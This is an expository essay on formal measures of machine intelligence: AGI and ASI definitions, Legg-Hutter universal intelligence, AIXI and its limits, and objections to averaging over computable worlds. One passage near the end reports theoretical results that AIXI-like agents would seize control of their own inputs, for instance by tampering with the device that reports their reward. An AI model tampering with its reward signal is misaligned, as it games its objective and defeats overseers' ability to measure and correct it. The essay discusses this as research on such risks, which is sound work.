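Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They require an ASI (artificial superintelligence) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and to do so at least about ten times faster. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have about a year to do better. It must do this in virtually all fields, so AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, does not count.

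The 2010 date closes a loophole, because experts with unlimited time and technology could otherwise build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no system could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues also consider a possibly even more demanding definition, under which an ASI does virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. A system at the level of a human expert in every field would fall between AGI and ASI.

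An ASI may consist of millions of copies that share what they learn. If one of a thousand robots falls down the stairs, the other 999 can learn from the accident without falling.

Useful planning requires much less than superintelligence. An agent only has to do clearly better than simple habits at reaching distant goals, and only in one field. A program that schedules freight can meet this standard without being able to hold a conversation.

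### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Both AGI and ASI are defined by comparison with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a scale that does not depend on people at all. They took ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for an agent with policy $\pi$ is

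$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum covers every computable environment $\mu$ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter capped the total so that they would not have to choose a horizon, since any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess.

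The two-lever example gives a small version of the score. Suppose worlds G and B, with weights 1/5 and 4/5, are the only environments and the agent has 100 pulls. The table gives the average reward per pull.

| Policy | World G | World B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R first, then adapt | 1 | 0.495 | 0.596 |

AIXI follows the policy in the last row. An agent that always pulls L does slightly better in world B, but no policy has a higher overall score. The same is true under the full formula, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximize exactly this weighted sum. AIXI therefore has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence by definition, and its ranking doesn't show which designs work well.

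Legg and Hutter also rank some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. An agent that merely records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

Looking ahead raises the score further. In one environment, a playground slide, an agent that rests twice at the bottom collects 1/32 and then 1/64. If it climbs the slide instead, it gets nothing for the climb and 1/4 for the ride down. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb and earn more than five times as much.

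Nobody can calculate a real agent's exact score, because $K(\mu)$ is incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a large sample of simulated environments, with a computable substitute such as Levin's $Kt$ in place of $K$. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses $Kt$ to grade puzzles for people. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9 on its scale. But the test's puzzles, which involve continuing sequences or filling gaps in them, do not respond to anything the person does.

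### The same data for both sides

Comparing AIXI with a trained system can easily mislead, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. It has only the universal prior before its first percept, while a trained model has already learned from an enormous amount of data.

Suppose a model's training data show that the present environment is world G, and only three pulls remain. The model pulls R every time and gets 3. AIXI, without those data, gives G a weight of 1/5, pulls L three times and gets 1.5. The model's higher total isn't evidence of better planning, because AIXI would also pull R if its history included the same records.

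This is why Genewein and colleagues would give AIXI a trained model's data before comparing the two. If AIXI starts without data, the fair comparison is with a network's architecture and training algorithm together, measured by the total reward they collect while learning.

A trained system therefore doesn't have to learn as efficiently as AIXI to plan usefully. If a company can safely collect a thousand times more data than AIXI would need, its robot may plan as well as AIXI would. Efficiency still matters when the robot encounters something its data didn't cover.

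### A message that AIXI can read for free

Hutter's example of an RSA-encrypted message shows how far AIXI is from any physical system. Small numbers are enough to show how the cipher works.

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3.
2. The sender wants to send the number 4. The third power of 4 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, so the sender transmits 31.
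3. The recipient multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, then finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, the secret exponent.
4. The seventh power of 31 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, which recovers the message.

An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31. To find the secret exponent in the same way, they need the factors of 33, which are easy to find. Real keys use numbers of 2,048 bits or more. By common estimates, the best known methods for ordinary computers would need around $10^{34}$ operations to factor a 2,048-bit number, or about 300 million years at a billion billion operations per second.

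If AIXI observes a series of encrypted exchanges and sees the plain text of each message afterwards, it soon learns the short decrypting program and can predict the plain text of the next message before seeing it. The difficulty of factoring is no obstacle, because AIXI's definition does not count computing steps.

A real system could discover the same short program and still be unable to finish running it. AIXItl would stop the program when its time ran out. An ASI might find a faster way to factor, which nobody has proved impossible, or build a quantum computer large enough to do it. It might also persuade the recipient to reveal the message, though even an ordinary planner can ask for it.

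Even AIXI cannot decrypt every message. If the sender adds a random key as long as the message and never uses the key again, every message of that length is compatible with what the eavesdropper sees. AIXI can then only guess from context, because unlimited computing cannot supply the missing information.

### Four levels of capability

The table compares a useful planner with the three more demanding standards. The entries for ASI follow from its definition and known physical limits, not from observation.

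| | Prior knowledge | Computing | Search | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful planner | Good knowledge of its own field | Enough to answer in time | A few promising plans, with changes as results arrive | To the next chance to correct, and further before irreversible steps |
| Human-level system | Broad knowledge, much of it from other people | About 20 watts in a brain, possibly far more in a machine | A few plans made of large steps | Days for the weather, years for a building or a career |
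| ASI | More than an entire research field has | Very large but finite | Many plans at once, with learned judgment about which to test | Further where better data help, but still subject to chaos and slow experiments |
| AIXI | Only the universal prior, plus any history it receives | Infinite | Every future up to the horizon | The best that its prior and history allow |

AIXI needs the least prior knowledge because it has unlimited computing power. A physical system has limited computing power, so it needs knowledge that rules out most plans before it tests them. An artificial superintelligence would therefore differ from AIXI in how it plans as well as in how capable it is.

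AIXI's foresight also has limits. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty \$10 notes and points to each in turn. A player who answers "yes" gets the note, and one who answers "no" gets nothing. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will say "yes" again, not knowing that the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who failed to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. AIXI would presumably say "yes" if nothing in its history suggested the danger.

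### The argument from human planning

People meet the standard for useful planning, but they are not superintelligent, since superintelligence means being far better than people. They build houses, raise children and run companies. Building a house requires ordering the timber before it is needed, setting money aside for later stages and changing the schedule when the roofer is late. No short list of habits is enough to do all this.

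People are not universal agents. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is set up to process input from the human senses. A person given a camera's output as a stream of millions of numbers could hardly use it to steer a robot, although AIXI could learn to. Legg and Hutter consider it possible that people have no more universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms.

People also look ahead only a limited distance. Legg and Hutter suggest that someone aged $k$ rarely plans more than about $k$ years ahead. For a 40-year-old that is more than a billion seconds, but people plan in large steps, such as a degree, a move or a mortgage, and leave the details for later.

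Ordinary brains are strong evidence about the resources planning requires once a planner exists. Since they can plan, no law of physics or computation can require useful planners to resemble AIXI. They are weaker evidence about the resources needed to produce such a planner, because the evolutionary search that led to the brain took billions of years.

### What evolution had to search

Evolution cannot have searched exhaustively. If $10^{40}$ organisms have lived and each tested a different program, together they could have covered all programs of up to about 133 bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits each. Much of it has nothing to do with planning, but even a thousandth of it, six million bits, would be far too long for an exhaustive search.

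Evolution got further because it kept partial improvements. An animal that remembers one more hiding place survives a little more often, and its descendants can improve on that. The human case is thus an example of guided search, and it is no reason to think that a planner's designers must need AIXItl's factor of $2^l$ in computation.

The fact that evolution produced planners does not show that guided search takes little compute. We could not ask the question if evolution had failed, so our existence is weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds. If a thousand planets each had a one in a thousand chance of producing planners, the inhabitants of a planet that succeeded might wrongly conclude that success was almost certain.

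People also receive a lot of help after birth. By the age of 20, someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 420 million seconds of experience. Parents prevent many irreversible mistakes, and schools pass on the results of other people's planning. The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) suggests that human intelligence evolved because people had to model one another to plan together. If so, a human brain in isolation does not include everything that planning requires.

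A machine does not have to repeat evolution's search if it can learn from the results. Human text contains plans, explanations and accounts of failure, and language-model agents trained on it already complete software projects that would take a skilled person two days. These records have evidently replaced much of the search, at least in software. The evidence is weaker for physical skills such as handling unfamiliar objects, which people learn mostly by practice and rarely write down in detail.

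### What AIXI is good for

Useful planners and even superintelligences are far from AIXI, but people who design planners may still have reason to study it. In 2003, Hutter wrote that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The word "unbiased" is hard to defend now that his later work with Jan Leike has shown how much depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory but say it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

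Legg and Hutter defend incomputable standards by comparing them with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity that would allow a shorter description, and no program can check this in general. Statisticians can still test a sequence for many particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

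A standard is most useful when someone can calculate how far a system falls short of it. In the lever game with 20 pulls, the best possible average is 11.6, so a planner that averages 11.5 has almost nothing left to gain. Nobody can calculate the corresponding figure for a household robot, because the theory shows only that one exists for a given prior.

Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard argue that AIXI can also help researchers study advanced agents, even if nobody ever builds one that way, because its exact definition allows proofs about agents that explore and learn their own model of the world. For example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would take direct control of their own inputs if they could. In the two-lever example, such an agent might tamper with the device that reports its reward instead of looking for the better lever. Hibbard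 found conditions under which an agent avoids this, including that it judges outcomes by its own model of the world rather than by a reward signal.

These results identify a plan that a strong enough planner might find, which is useful to know before building such a planner. They do not show that a weaker planner would find the plan, or that a system trained in another way would pursue it.

Critics in online forums doubt that AIXI will lead to general AI. Its computable approximations look to them like brute-force search. One critic accepted that any successful AI could count as an approximation of AIXI, but only in the sense that a hot-air balloon is a step toward landing on the Moon. He argued that if such a system worked, new ideas would deserve the credit, not AIXI. A defender replied that any general problem solver must be slow on the hardest problems, and that AIXI might inspire some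 of those new ideas.

So far, the history of AI mostly supports the critics. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, acknowledge that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also write that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, even chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. But not every approximation relies on brute force. MC-AIXI-CTW uses a fast formula to average over an astronomical number of models and samples possible futures selectively, though it has mastered only small games. The critics' objection also doesn't refute Muehlhauser and Hibbard's argument, since a theoretical model can be worth studying even if it isn't a plan for building a system.

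### An average over the wrong worlds

A more basic objection is that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for an agent that will act in only one. If our world takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight in the Legg-Hutter score is about $10^{-301}$. A high score is not sufficient for useful planning, because an agent could match AIXI in every other world and fail completely in ours with almost no loss of score. Nor is it necessary, because an agent that planned superbly in our world and failed in all others would score almost zero.

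The formula does not rule out an agent that scores very high and fails only in our world. Legg and Hutter can reply that this would be strange, because an agent with such a score must do well in most simple worlds and reasonably well in many complex ones. This reply is reasonable for an agent whose ability comes from general methods, but it relies on an expectation about how people build agents.

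*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Ockham's principle to justify the weights given to those environments. Legg and Hutter support the principle with the intelligence-test question of which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives those four numbers, followed by 58.

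A prediction about a sequence can soon be checked against the next number, but other missing data can be harder to get. If doctors have given a drug only to their healthier patients, the records do not show how sicker ones would respond. A preference for short programs will still favor some answer, but nothing in the records supports it. To choose a treatment for a sicker patient, a planner needs either a trial or medical knowledge about how the drug works.

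Genewein and colleagues discuss limiting the set of tasks to those of present and future human interest. If the limit is strict, AIXI loses many of its guarantees, and the agent may be helpless when something outside the set occurs. Giving the favored tasks more weight without excluding the others avoids most of these problems. For example, a designer could give half the total weight to household tasks and spread the other half over all computable worlds as before. Each of those worlds then keeps at least half its former weight, which adds at most 0.69 to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error.

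The objection is therefore easy to meet in theory, but in practice someone has to specify which tasks deserve the extra weight, and nobody can write down a program for everything that happens in a home. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on them. The data then determine the weights, so situations they rarely cover get little weight, however important those situations are.
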